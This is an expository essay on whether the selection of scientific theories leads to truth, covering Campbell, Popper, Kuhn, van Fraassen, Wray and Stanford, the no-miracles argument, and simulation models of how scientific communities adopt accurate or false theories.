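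A false theory can lead to discoveries. Downes gives the example of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Priestley was an excellent experimenter and isolated the gas now called oxygen, which he took to be air without phlogiston. Other chemists could use his result even though he remained wrong about what the gas was.

Campbell shared Maynard Smith's worry that Hull's mechanism also operates outside science. He had noticed that the evolutionary model fitted the Appalachian churches that his grandfather, uncle and cousins belonged to. Hull had relied on checking to answer the worry, and Campbell tried to explain what makes checking different.

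### The world as a selector

Campbell partly accepted the objection. He wrote that the analogy with biological evolution does nothing to justify scientific beliefs. A belief has support only to the extent that "the way the world is" has plausibly helped to select it over its rivals. Experiments matter because they allow the world to influence which belief is selected.

Campbell compares experiments to divination. Some caribou hunters roast a shoulder blade over a fire and use the cracks to determine which way they will go. The ceremony keeps the hunters' hunches from influencing the answer. In ancient Egypt, by contrast, some statues had hidden voice tubes through which priests could supply the answer themselves. Campbell says a good experiment resembles the hunters' ceremony, because scientists may hope for a particular result but cannot control it.

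To track the truth, a process must also be one that would tend to end in a different theory if the facts were different, a requirement the comparison leaves out. The ceremony is free from human wishes, but it fails this second requirement because the bone would crack in the same way wherever the caribou were. The survey of the Pacific floor met both requirements. The geophysicists could not choose what their magnetometers recorded, and if the sea floor had not been spreading, they would have had no reason to expect matching stripes on the two sides of the ridge.

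Evidence sometimes prevails over loyalty and power. In the early twentieth century, the biologist Arthur Darbishire was a student of Raphael Weldon, a leading opponent of Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity, and published data against the theory. William Bateson, who supported Mendel, questioned him about the data in private letters, and another critic attacked his analyses in print. Darbishire publicly admitted his errors and changed sides. Campbell attributes the change to the data and to a community in which Darbishire could change sides without losing his job. In the seventeenth century, Chinese emperors likewise replaced politically important court astronomers with Italians who had no social power but could predict eclipses.

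These cases show what can happen when a test gives a clear result. Campbell expected much less from the applied social sciences, where results are often unclear and the beliefs at stake are politically important. Even in physics, he thought, the world is only one selector among many. A scientific community also has to recruit students, publish journals and keep its members loyal, and these needs affect which beliefs survive. Campbell compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street. The mosaic's appearance depends partly on the street and partly on the size of the stones and the colour of the cement. In the example of accuracy and appeal, *b* can be small but never zero.

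Historians would have to work out how often the world has the larger influence. Campbell thought that three well-known books by sociologists about laboratories contained about a hundred cases of scientists taking up or dropping an idea. In some, they dropped it to avoid offending the head of the laboratory, and in others because they had tried it and it had not worked. He proposed sorting the cases by cause, but had not done so himself.

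### Closer to the truth

Popper believed that science could make progress even if all its theories were false, as long as later ones were closer to the truth. In the 1960s he defined a new theory as closer to the truth than an old one if it keeps all the old theory's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this definition when compared with another false theory. Suppose the new theory implies a truth that the old one does not. Joining that truth to any falsehood the new theory implies gives a false statement that the new theory implies and the old one did not. Suppose instead that the new theory drops one of the old theory's falsehoods, *g*, but still implies another, *f*. In standard logic, "if *f*, then *g*" is true because *f* is false. The old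 theory implied this statement because it implied *g*. The new theory cannot imply it, since together with *f* it would imply *g*, so the new theory has lost a true consequence.

Philosophers have since proposed other definitions, many based on how closely the situation a theory describes resembles the real one. If there are eight planets, a theory that there are seven is then closer to the truth than a theory that there are five. But a definition of closeness cannot show that selection brings scientists closer to the truth. That would require surviving severe tests to be a sign of closeness. Popper had spent much of his career arguing that science does not need inductive reasoning, but he suggested that surviving such tests is a sign of closeness, and admitted that there might be a "whiff" of induction in the suggestion.

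### Progress without a final aim

At the end of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn compared the growth of science with Darwin's theory of evolution. Before Darwin, many evolutionists thought that evolution moved towards a goal. Darwin explained how complex organisms could develop from simple ones without any goal, and Kuhn suggested that science might similarly advance from its beginnings without approaching a final truth. Later theories would be better at solving puzzles, but not necessarily better descriptions of what exists.

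The Stanford Encyclopedia says that Kuhn retreated from the analogy when critics attacked it but returned to it in a 1990 lecture, where he compared the growing number of scientific specialties to the formation of species. Many readers thought he was saying that scientists choose theories irrationally. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argues that Kuhn's more radical challenge was to the idea that the theories scientists choose are close to the truth. On this reading, Kuhn accepts the numbered argument and sees no need to answer it. Downes similarly thinks that scientific change starts from the ideas and instruments scientists already have and has no predetermined goal, and that theories survive if they succeed by scientific standards.

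Kuhn does not claim that selection leads to truth, but he still has to explain why it favours theories that solve puzzles over theories that are merely fashionable. This is easier than connecting selection with truth, because scientists can see for themselves whether a puzzle has been solved. But they also have to agree on what counts as a solution.

If standards of rationality are local, as Toulmin held, there are no permanent standards for judging whether selection leads to truth. The theory of land bridges met the standards of many American geologists in the 1930s, and plate tectonics met those of their successors. If each generation's standards apply only to its own theories, it is hard to see how the later geologists could say that they had learned something rather than just changed their minds.

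### When theories change the standards

According to Laudan's 1978 paper *Philosophy of Progress*, Toulmin's view contradicts the common beliefs that rational science must converge on the truth and that objective science must always use the same criteria. The criteria do seem to change, and theories are one cause. Jansson describes accepted beliefs as a filter through which people judge new ones. An idea that fits them passes more easily and, once accepted, becomes part of the filter. In science, a new theory may change what counts as evidence or as an explanation.

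To add this effect to the earlier example, let each theory's appeal equal its share of the field, on the assumption that scientists trained in a theory judge others by standards that suit it. Let *a* be 0.2 and *b* be 0.4, and let theories A and B again have accuracies of 1 and 0.5. Theory A now gains ground only if it already has more than 37.5% of the field. If it starts with 30%, it dies out, although it always makes better predictions than B. It can succeed from any starting share only if *b* is no greater than *a*/2, almost the same condition as before.

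Far fewer than 37.5% of American geologists believed in the early 1960s that continents move, but the theory still won. In terms of the example, the magnetic evidence must have made the theory's advantage in accuracy large enough to outweigh the standards that favoured fixed continents.

Standards can also improve in response to evidence. Campbell regarded scientific methods as products of cultural evolution, and agreed with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that scientists develop new criteria as new choices give them new arguments. He contrasted sham operations, which researchers studying the effects of brain surgery stopped using, with double-blind trials, which drug researchers have kept. Sham operations were meant to rule out surgical shock as the cause of changes in behaviour. In double-blind trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. If scientists keep the precautions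 that still guard against plausible errors and drop the others, the world has some influence on their standards as well as on their theories.

That influence depends on scientists sharing some aim. For example, the 1989 trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats could change how cardiologists judged the drugs because both sides already agreed that the drugs were meant to keep patients alive.

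## Whether selection explains the success of science

Realists answer the charge that selection gives no reason to expect truth by pointing to the success of science. Many philosophers think a success like the prediction of magnetic stripes on the sea floor would be hard to understand if the theory behind it were badly wrong. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that on any view except realism, the success of science would have to be a miracle. Some of his opponents reply that selection can explain this success without assuming that scientific theories are true.

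### The no-miracles argument

In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave takes a theory's "success" to mean its true predictions about observable things, along with the technology that often depends on them. We can expect a true theory's predictions about such things to be correct, while a theory that is wrong about what exists could keep making correct predictions for a long time only by an extraordinary coincidence. Truth therefore seems to be the best explanation of a theory's success.

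Inferring that the best explanation is true can lead to mistakes. The hypothesis that Martians put marine fossils on mountain tops would explain why the fossils are there, but that is not a good reason to believe it, even if nobody has a better idea. Musgrave defends a weaker principle, that it is reasonable to tentatively believe the best available explanation. Someone who hears scratching in the wall and finds cheese missing can reasonably believe there is a mouse, even if they turn out to be wrong. Critics can still reject this principle, because all the available explanations may be bad.

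Another objection is that a successful theory's chance of being true depends on how often scientists propose true theories. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, credits it to P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender. Suppose every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do. If one proposed theory in a thousand is true, about fifty false theories succeed for every true one, so a successful theory has only a 2% chance of being true. If half of all proposed theories are true, the chance is 95%.

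Success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by twenty in both cases. To conclude that successful theories are probably true, a realist also needs to know what proportion of proposed theories are true. The earlier dispute about blind variation matters here because knowledge that guides scientists towards true theories would raise that proportion.

### Van Fraassen's mouse

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen offered a Darwinian explanation instead. Augustine had said that a mouse runs from a cat because it perceives that the cat is its enemy, so its thought matches the facts. A Darwinian can say that only species that coped with their enemies have survived. Theories also face fierce competition, van Fraassen wrote, and "only the successful theories survive". On his account, we have successful theories because scientists discarded the others.

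This explanation does not imply that the surviving theories are false. Van Fraassen thought science aims at empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things is true, even if it is wrong about everything else.

Van Fraassen calls a theory successful if it fits observable regularities. If "successful" only meant that a theory had survived, his explanation would be empty. Because success and survival are different, the explanation depends on a factual claim, that scientists drop theories whose predictions fail. They don't always do this. Psychologists, for example, kept citing papers that had failed to replicate, although those papers reported findings rather than theories. If selection explains success, fields that tolerate failed predictions should end up with less successful theories.

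### Why these theories succeed

Realists object that selection explains why the theories we hold are successful, but not why any particular theory succeeds. In Jarrett Leplin's example, the qualifying rounds at Wimbledon explain why the finalists are great players, but a particular finalist got through those rounds because he or she was already a great player. Peter Lipton made the same point with a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member has it.

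Musgrave raised this objection as well, and Philip Kitcher called van Fraassen's account "a relatively shallow level of Darwinian explanation". Kitcher thought that a biologist would go on to ask how an organism's features suit its environment, and that a philosopher should likewise ask what makes a theory predict well. Lyons (2003) says in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory* that van Fraassen had noticed the gap first and mentioned it in a footnote.

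Biologists explain the traits of both populations and individuals. A population of elephants has long trunks because elephants with long trunks survived and reproduced better than others. An individual elephant has a long trunk because of the genes it inherited and the way it developed. Park (2022), in *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, discusses Kok Yong Lee's argument that the success of theories can also be explained in these two ways. On Lee's view, selection explains how we came to have successful theories, and truth is the mechanism that makes each one succeed, so the two explanations complement each other.

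Park replies that explanations complement each other only if both are true. Nobody thinks that Zeus's anger complements colliding air masses as an explanation of lightning. But Park accepts that the realist and selectionist explanations are compatible. If they are, van Fraassen's account cannot refute realism, because the theories left after scientists discarded the failures might be true. Their compatibility also doesn't show that theories succeed because they are true. Successful theories might succeed for different reasons, just as red-haired people do not all have the same gene variants.

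Van Fraassen had a separate explanation for the success of particular theories. He held that a theory succeeds because the regularities it describes hold among observable things, and that even realists must admit that some regularities have no further explanation. Many realists find this unsatisfying, since a false theory that happened to describe all the regularities correctly would seem miraculous.

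Boyce (2018), in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, argues that the selectionist can accept the coincidence. Boyce imagines a customer of a company that supplies psychics, who picks a number from 000 to 999 at random. A psychic called Clara reports it correctly without any hint. The customer is impressed until learning that 100,000 candidates guessed and that the company chose Clara at random from those who were right. About 100 of them would have been right by luck. It is still surprising that Clara in particular guessed correctly, but the customer can explain it without psychic powers.

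If one of the 100,000 candidates really is psychic, Clara's selection raises the chance that it is her from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so she is still almost certainly a lucky guesser. Before learning her name, the customer could have worked out that whoever was selected had about a 1% chance of being psychic. Boyce concludes that if selection explains why scientists end up with successful theories, antirealists do not also have to explain why each theory succeeds.

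This conclusion is conditional, and Boyce does not claim that selection in fact explains scientists' choices. But the argument does move the dispute to a better question, about continued success. Engineers and navigators rely on successful theories to keep working, while Clara's customer has no reason to expect a second correct answer.

### Lucky survivors

Suppose 1,024 theories face a series of tests, and each theory passes each test by luck half the time. About 512 should pass the first test, 256 should pass the first two, and one should be left after ten. Anyone who saw only that theory would find a perfect record. Yet its chance of passing the eleventh test is still one half, because its earlier results were luck.

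If 100,000 theories each had an even chance of passing any given test, about 100 would survive ten tests, and about 50 of those would fail the eleventh. If 95 of them passed the eleventh instead, luck and filtering could not explain the result, and some of the theories must have been better than others from the start.

The table shows what a filter does when ten of the 1,024 theories have a 95% chance of passing each test and the rest still have a 50% chance.

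| Theories | At the start | Expected after ten tests | Expected to pass the eleventh as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of passing each test | 1,014 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% chance of passing each test | 10 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| All | 1,024 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Selection raises the average chance of passing a test from about 50% at the start to 89% among the survivors, although no theory has changed. But the filter works only because ten reliable theories were available, and realists are right that it does not explain what made them reliable. The table would look the same, however, if the ten theories were false but predicted well, as Tycho's system did for the positions of the planets. Passing new tests is evidence against pure luck, but not by itself evidence that a theory is right about unobservable things.

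Realists often point to novel predictions, which concern phenomena that a theory was not designed to fit. James Robert Brown argued that the Darwinian analogy fails here. He compared a novel prediction to a radical change of environment. Most species could not survive such a change, but scientists' theories make correct novel predictions more often than chance would allow.

Boyce gives the selectionist two answers. One is that the failures should be counted too, since scientists have dropped many theories whose novel predictions turned out wrong. Evidence of a high success rate would have to include them, but philosophers on both sides have argued mostly from individual episodes.

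The other answer is that testing may favour a property that is correlated with novel success. Boyce compares this to a club that admits only rich people and therefore has unusually many lottery winners, although being rich is not what made them win. Rigorous tests might similarly favour empirically adequate theories, which would then make correct new predictions. This fits the table if empirical adequacy replaces the 95% chance. Accepting this answer, however, means conceding that luck and a filter are not enough to explain novel success.

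### Wray's defence

The philosopher K. Brad Wray has developed van Fraassen's two paragraphs into a full account of scientific success. Wray thinks selection should explain why scientists have successful theories at all, rather than why a particular theory is successful. Wray finds it less surprising than realists do that scientists have such theories, because a theory only has to do better than its rivals. Medieval astronomers, for example, were generally content to place a planet in the correct sign of the zodiac, to within about fifteen degrees, so a theory that succeeded by their standard could fail by a modern one.

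Wray also claims that selection explains the failures of science. If theories succeed because they are true, it is puzzling that scientists later rejected so many successful ones. On Wray's account, a theory survives as long as it meets current standards and no better rival exists, so new instruments, interests or competitors can end its success. For example, Newton's theory of gravity was the best available until Einstein proposed a better one. A realist can also explain this case by saying Newton's theory was approximately true, but would need a different explanation for theories that now seem completely mistaken.

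In *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, Park (2014) argues that Wray's appeal to past failures undermines his own selectionist explanation of the success of science. If the record of discarded theories shows that current ones are probably false, then evolutionary theory, which Wray uses in that explanation, is probably false too. This objection is stronger against a literal application of biology than against selection in general. For example, a shopkeeper who throws away every broken lamp can explain why the remaining lamps work without relying on evolutionary theory.

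Wray has more difficulty explaining why successful theories should remain successful. He says that we are not surprised when a species goes on surviving, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. However, most species that have ever lived are extinct, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a theory's success to last over long periods. Testing a theory in a new way also resembles changing a species' environment, which is one of Wray's exceptions. And a species can survive without the equivalent of accurate predictions, just as a false theory can keep its adherents.

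*Darwinian-Selectionist Explanation, Radical Theory Change, and the Observable-Unobservable Dichotomy* (Shech 2022) argues that Wray needs to take a position on inductive inference. The 1,024 theories show why. Someone who knows only that a theory has passed ten tests cannot tell whether its probability of passing the eleventh is 50% or 95%. A selectionist who expects it to pass must have some reason, beyond the theory's survival, to think that past success is a guide to future success.

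Selectionists disagree about what selects theories. Wray emphasises that scientists' interests determine the standards of success, and that a community can change those standards so that some theory always passes. Van der Merwe objects that science would then resemble art, where tastes change quickly and unpredictably. He thinks methods of choosing theories are more stable because scientists insist that a theory make claims about the physical world that could turn out false. Wray accepts that scientists tend to discard theories that fail to account for observations, so the two disagree about whether observation or the community's interests take priority.

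Polynesian canoes are subject to both kinds of selection. A badly designed canoe sinks, while an unfashionable carving only displeases people. Rogers and Ehrlich found in 2008 that functional features of canoes had changed more slowly than decorative ones, which fits van der Merwe's distinction. But a canoe does not represent the sea, however well it floats, so its success cannot show that a successful theory is true.

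### Stanford's explanation

In the 1960s the philosopher Jack Smart explained how a false theory can succeed. A follower of Copernicus could assume that Copernicus was right and prove that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy gave almost the same planetary positions as Copernicus's theory. This would explain why Ptolemy's astronomy predicted those positions well. Smart intended this to support realism.

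In *An Antirealist Explanation of the Success of Science*, Stanford (2000) argues that a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory of its subject, whatever that theory is. This explains a particular theory's success by one of its own features, as realists had demanded, but does not require the theory to be true. Stanford thinks it explains successful novel predictions just as well as the theory's truth would.

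Musgrave replies that the details of the true theory matter. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards among the stars. In Copernicus's theory, this happens because the Earth overtakes Mars in its yearly orbit around the Sun. Ptolemy reproduced the effect by having Mars move on a small circle, called an epicycle, in step with the Sun's yearly motion. His prediction succeeded because the epicycle copied the effect of the Earth's orbit, and saying only that the two theories agree leaves this out.

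Musgrave has a good case that Stanford's explanation is incomplete. It may come close to repeating what it should explain, since saying that a theory's predictions are close to those of the true theory is almost the same as saying they are close to correct. In *Predictive Similarity and the Success of Science* (2001), Stathis Psillos also argues that Stanford fails to explain success satisfactorily, and doubts that the account is really antirealist. But the example of Mars shows that a theory can succeed by matching one part of the truth while being wrong about whether the Earth moves, so it does not vindicate the no-miracles argument.

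Lyons defends other antirealist explanations against the charge of circularity. The claim that a theory is empirically adequate covers predictions nobody has checked, so it goes beyond the theory's success so far. Musgrave finds such explanations hollow. He says that wet streets can be explained by rain, but not by the fact that things look as if it were raining.

Lyons also points out that truth does not guarantee success. Scientists can seldom derive a prediction from a theory without further assumptions, and if these are false, a true theory can give a false prediction. Early critics of Copernicus expected nearby stars to shift their apparent positions over the year if the Earth moved. They saw no shift because the stars were much farther away than they had assumed.

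Many theories now considered false made correct novel predictions. Lyons lists thirteen, including caloric theory (which treated heat as a fluid), Maxwell's theory of the ether and Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Neither strict truth nor empirical adequacy can explain their success, because they also made incorrect predictions. A realist can reply that the theories were approximately true, or that the parts that produced the correct predictions were true. Testing the second reply would require a way to identify the true parts other than choosing those that later theories kept.

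Stanford's unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does, but Magnus (2009) thinks the most coherent account of science would be antirealist only in some respects and about some theories. The evidence for plate tectonics might then justify belief in moving plates without settling what to believe about fundamental physics.

### What realism predicts

Scientists usually reject an explanation unless it makes new predictions or connects facts that had seemed unrelated. In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold argues that the realist explanation of science's success, that successful theories are true, does neither. For example, geologists who accept plate tectonics can derive the same predictions about the sea floor whether or not they add that the theory is true. This is a problem mainly for realists who say that philosophers should use only the methods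 of science.

Realists also need to say what it means for a false theory to be roughly true. Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, proposes measuring truthlikeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a theory gives to possible outcomes with their true probabilities. If *p* is the true probability of an outcome and *q* is the theory's, the divergence is

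D = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A theory that gives heads a probability of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.02, while one that gives it 0.9 has a divergence of 0.51. The first theory is closer to the truth, and a gambler who used it would do better.

This definition makes the link between truthlikeness and successful prediction easy to explain. But when the outcomes are observations, two theories that give them the same probabilities are equally truthlike, however else they differ. The Copernican and Tychonic systems could then be equally close to the truth about the planets' positions in the sky, although the Earth moves only in the Copernican system. This kind of realism is easier to defend, but hard to distinguish from Stanford's view that successful theories merely predict what the true theory would.

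## When communities select accurate theories

A historian studying how often scientists adopt the more accurate of two theories usually has to judge accuracy by what scientists believe today, and those beliefs come from the same process the historian is studying. Simulations avoid this problem because the programmer decides which theory is correct, lets simulated scientists (agents) gather evidence and influence one another, and checks what they end up believing. The programmer can also change one habit at a time, such as how readily agents copy successful colleagues.

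A simulation can show whether a habit that seems harmless would lead a community to the wrong theory, and how strong the habit would have to be. It cannot show on its own whether real scientists behave like the simulated agents. Four models published between 2007 and 2026 cover four such habits: copying colleagues who seem successful, sharing results quickly, favouring one's own school, and leaving failures unpublished.

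### Copying theories that look successful

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of communities whose members build theories from data and copy parts of one another's theories. Each simulated world has between three and eight variables, which follow regular patterns in some regions and are only noise elsewhere. Between 20 and 200 agents carry out 2,500 experiments in total, exchange some of their data, and try to predict what further experiments would show. Each agent's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and can hold only a few patterns.

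Every theory gets two scores. Its perceived performance is how well it fits the data that agents have collected, including the data used to build it. Its actual performance is how well it predicts new points from the simulated world that the agents never see. The programmers test each theory only on the region its community studies, so specialists aren't penalized for ignoring the rest.

Agents are more likely to copy others when their own theories fit poorly, and well-fitting theories are more likely to be copied. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls the strength of this success bias. If one theory's error is a unit lower than another's, agents are e^(1/*T*) times as likely to copy from it, other things being equal. This ratio is 1.1 when *T* is 10 and 7.4 when *T* is 0.5. The copier adopts some of the other theory's patterns and keeps the rest of its own.

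Agents overestimated their theories even when they copied nobody, probably in part because they had fitted their theories to noise in the data. The gap between perceived and actual performance was wider in worlds with more variables (rank correlation 0.82), because perceived performance stayed about the same while actual performance fell.

Success bias widened the gap further. The table shows how strongly it correlated with different measures of performance, on a scale from −1 to +1.

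| Measure | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Average perceived performance | +0.17 |
| Average actual performance | −0.05 |
| Actual performance of the worst quarter of theories | +0.36 |
| Actual performance of the best quarter of theories | −0.57 |

Copying successful colleagues made theories look better and become more alike, but it didn't make them more accurate on average. Among agents studying the same region, predictions typically differed about a quarter as much under strong success bias as under weak. When theories become more alike, the worst tend to improve and the best tend to decline, even if average accuracy hardly changes. Louis and Dubova argue that the community also loses the variety that would have led to better theories.

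The decline of the best theories matters less if nobody can identify them. Agents with little success bias had better top theories but couldn't tell which ones they were. A real community would need a later, better test to identify them, so success bias does the most harm in fields that eventually develop such a test.

Flexible theories made matters worse, because a theory that can fit more patterns can also fit more noise. Among agents with the most flexible theories, influence had no detectable connection with accuracy. Yet ambitious agents would choose these theories. Louis and Dubova had a search program adjust four settings to maximise perceived performance, and in six worlds it settled on strong success bias and the most flexible theories allowed. Compared with settings chosen at random, its final choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived performance and the 32nd for actual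 performance.

These choices also concentrated influence in a few agents, about as unequally as citations are among real scientists. This similarity is weak evidence that scientists behave like the agents, since random copying also produces very unequal citation counts.

The most important assumption is that agents judge theories by data they already have. The magnetic stripes were a better guide for geologists because they tested a prediction made in advance. A community that gave more weight to new predictions than to a good fit with old data should be harder to mislead.

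### Giving up too early

Losing variety can do harm even when agents weigh their evidence correctly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

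The new treatment is better, but both tests give mildly disappointing results. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four researchers have heard both results, even the most optimistic lowers her estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better from 0.66 to 0.46. They all return to the old treatment, and because testing the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of this happening is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

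Zollman simulated larger groups using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups every agent saw everyone's results, and in others the agents formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed much sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse treatment. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six agents and found that networks with fewer connections were slower but more reliable. About four times as many agents switched treatments after disappointing results in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

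Economists have found another way communication can slow discovery. In the model in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), agents who expect to learn from their neighbours' experiments have less reason to run risky ones themselves.

Strong opinions, like poor communication, can protect a theory. In 2010 Zollman showed that agents who start with extreme beliefs keep testing a theory through a run of unlucky results, which gives some support to Hull's view that science can do without impartial scientists. But Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that extreme beliefs and limited information together make disagreement last too long and leave the community worse off than either would alone.

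*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of Zollman's model with other settings, in which sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard. Zollman's original problem was hard because the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. An agent who tries the new treatment 1,000 times should expect 501 successes instead of 500, but chance typically moves the count by about 16. In groups of ten agents who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

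Isolation also improved accuracy less in larger groups and slowed them down more. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, and the ring found it in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected network.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that hiding data is an odd way to deal with having too little of it. A community can share all its results and still avoid giving up on a theory too early, if some researchers keep working on the less popular theory or if everyone demands more evidence before dropping it. Nobody knows which real fields are in the range where isolation would help, so the model is a poor basis for advising scientists to talk to one another less.

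### Judges who hold the theory

Agents in Zollman's model change their minds whenever the evidence warrants it. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, assume that established scientists never do. Two paradigms, Kuhn's word for the frameworks scientists work within, compete for a field, and one describes the world better. Scientists train students, who adopt their supervisor's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen established scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, a permanent post. Students of the better paradigm produce better research on average, so an unbiased evaluator would reject them less often.

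Let α be the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a student of the better paradigm. The field's power is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a student of the worse one, and β is 1 minus the power. Real evaluators favour their own side by a proportion ε. For example, if ε is 0.2, evaluators from the worse paradigm are 20% more likely than unbiased ones to reject students of the better paradigm, and 20% more likely to accept students of their own. The better paradigm wins from any starting point if

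power ≥ α + ε / (1 + ε)

If power is lower than this, the better paradigm wins only if its initial share of established scientists is greater than

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)]

With α at 0.3 and ε at 0.2, the power needed is 0.47. The better paradigm must start with more than 22% of the field if power is 0.40, and more than 37% if power is 0.35.

Suppose power is 0.40 and the better paradigm has 10% of the field. Unbiased evaluators would accept 70% of its students and 60% of its rival's. But evaluators favor their own paradigm, and nine in ten belong to the worse one, so the figures are about 65% and 70%. The worse paradigm grows faster, its adherents make up more of the next round of evaluators, and the better paradigm dies out. Without bias, the better paradigm would always win, though lower power would make this take longer. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack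 of experiments only slows the removal of false theories. In this model, that is true only if evaluators are unbiased.

Akerlof and Michaillat compare their result to an experiment with flour beetles. Entomologists in Chicago put two species in the same jar and expected the one better suited to the conditions to win, but sometimes the other did. Both species ate eggs, and each was more inclined to eat the other's, so the more numerous species could win even if it was less suited to the conditions.

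Doctors have sometimes had good tests of a treatment and ignored the results. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness had a death rate 76% higher than patients bled later. In 1942 an influential textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust pneumonia patients. In 1961, figures from the Cleveland Clinic indicated that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than much smaller operations. Seven years later it still made up 86% of breast cancer surgery. Trainee surgeons qualified by showing that they could perform the operation, so evidence against it had no effect on who became a surgeon.

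In these cases a worse practice survived the evidence against it, but Akerlof and Michaillat do not measure how much evaluators' loyalty contributed. Their model's assumption that nobody changes sides fits some fields badly, including American geology after 1966. The model is more relevant where the evidence is too weak to change established scientists' minds, or where they do not consider following the evidence part of their job.

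### Failures that nobody publishes

A community with open-minded members and no factions can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees only part of the evidence. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models researchers who keep testing a single claim until the community either accepts it as fact or rejects it. In the model, readers know the tests' error rates and update their beliefs correctly after each published result, but they don't account for unpublished results.

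Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and fails to support a true one 40% of the time. A positive result is then 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies those odds by 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, so it takes nearly three negative results to cancel one positive result.

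Out of 1,000 tests of a false claim, about 50 will be positive and 950 negative. If all the positive results are published but only 10% of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive and 95 negative results. That is fewer than two negatives for each positive, so on average readers become more confident in the false claim. If 20% of the negative results are published, readers see 190 of them and tend to reject the claim. With these error rates and a demanding standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

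Actual publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 studies with positive results, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, three were published as negative and five as positive.

Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim does not always make a community more accurate. If each new publication tends to raise belief in a false claim, a higher standard only allows more publications to raise it further. When tests had a 25% false positive rate and journals published fewer than about 30% of negative results, stricter standards increased the number of false claims accepted. True claims were seldom rejected, because publication bias also raises belief in them.

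Editors may already provide a partial remedy, because a negative result is more surprising, and so easier to publish, when everyone believes the claim. Adding this effect to the model made false claims much less likely to become accepted facts. But authors can still omit a published result from their citations, as most did with the critical papers on beta amyloid.

### When the remedies conflict

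Better tests reduce the harm done by communication patterns, biased evaluators and unpublished negative results. In Zollman's networks, the pattern of communication stops mattering once one treatment is clearly better. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the worse paradigm dies out despite biased evaluators if power is high enough. Under the formulas of Nissen and colleagues, if tests detect 80% of true claims and have a false positive rate of 25%, belief in a false claim rises on average unless negative results are published at more than about 29% of the rate for positive ones. If the false positive rate is 5%, that threshold falls to about 9%.

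The models seem to disagree about whether scientists should share all their results because they differ in what happens after researchers lose confidence in an idea. Nissen and colleagues found no advantage in holding back results, while Zollman found that groups sometimes did better when agents saw fewer of them. In Nissen and colleagues' model, researchers keep testing a claim until the community has settled the matter, so every extra result helps. In Zollman's, agents stop testing a treatment as soon as they think it is worse, so a run of unlucky results can end the research. A field that publishes all its failures therefore also needs someone who will keep working on an idea after a few failed tests.

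Selecting accurate theories also requires evaluators whose views don't simply reflect which theory is ahead. Hull's systematists had such evaluators as long as neither school supplied most of the referees. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, evaluators lose this independence automatically, because when a paradigm's supporters gain posts, they also gain votes on the next appointments. Success bias has a similar effect in Louis and Dubova's model, where most agents go on to work on the theories that currently look best.

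Continental drift may have survived because the people who could reject it did not control the jobs of everyone who might study it. The magnetic evidence of the 1950s came from British geophysicists, whose jobs did not depend on American geologists.

### Experiments with groups

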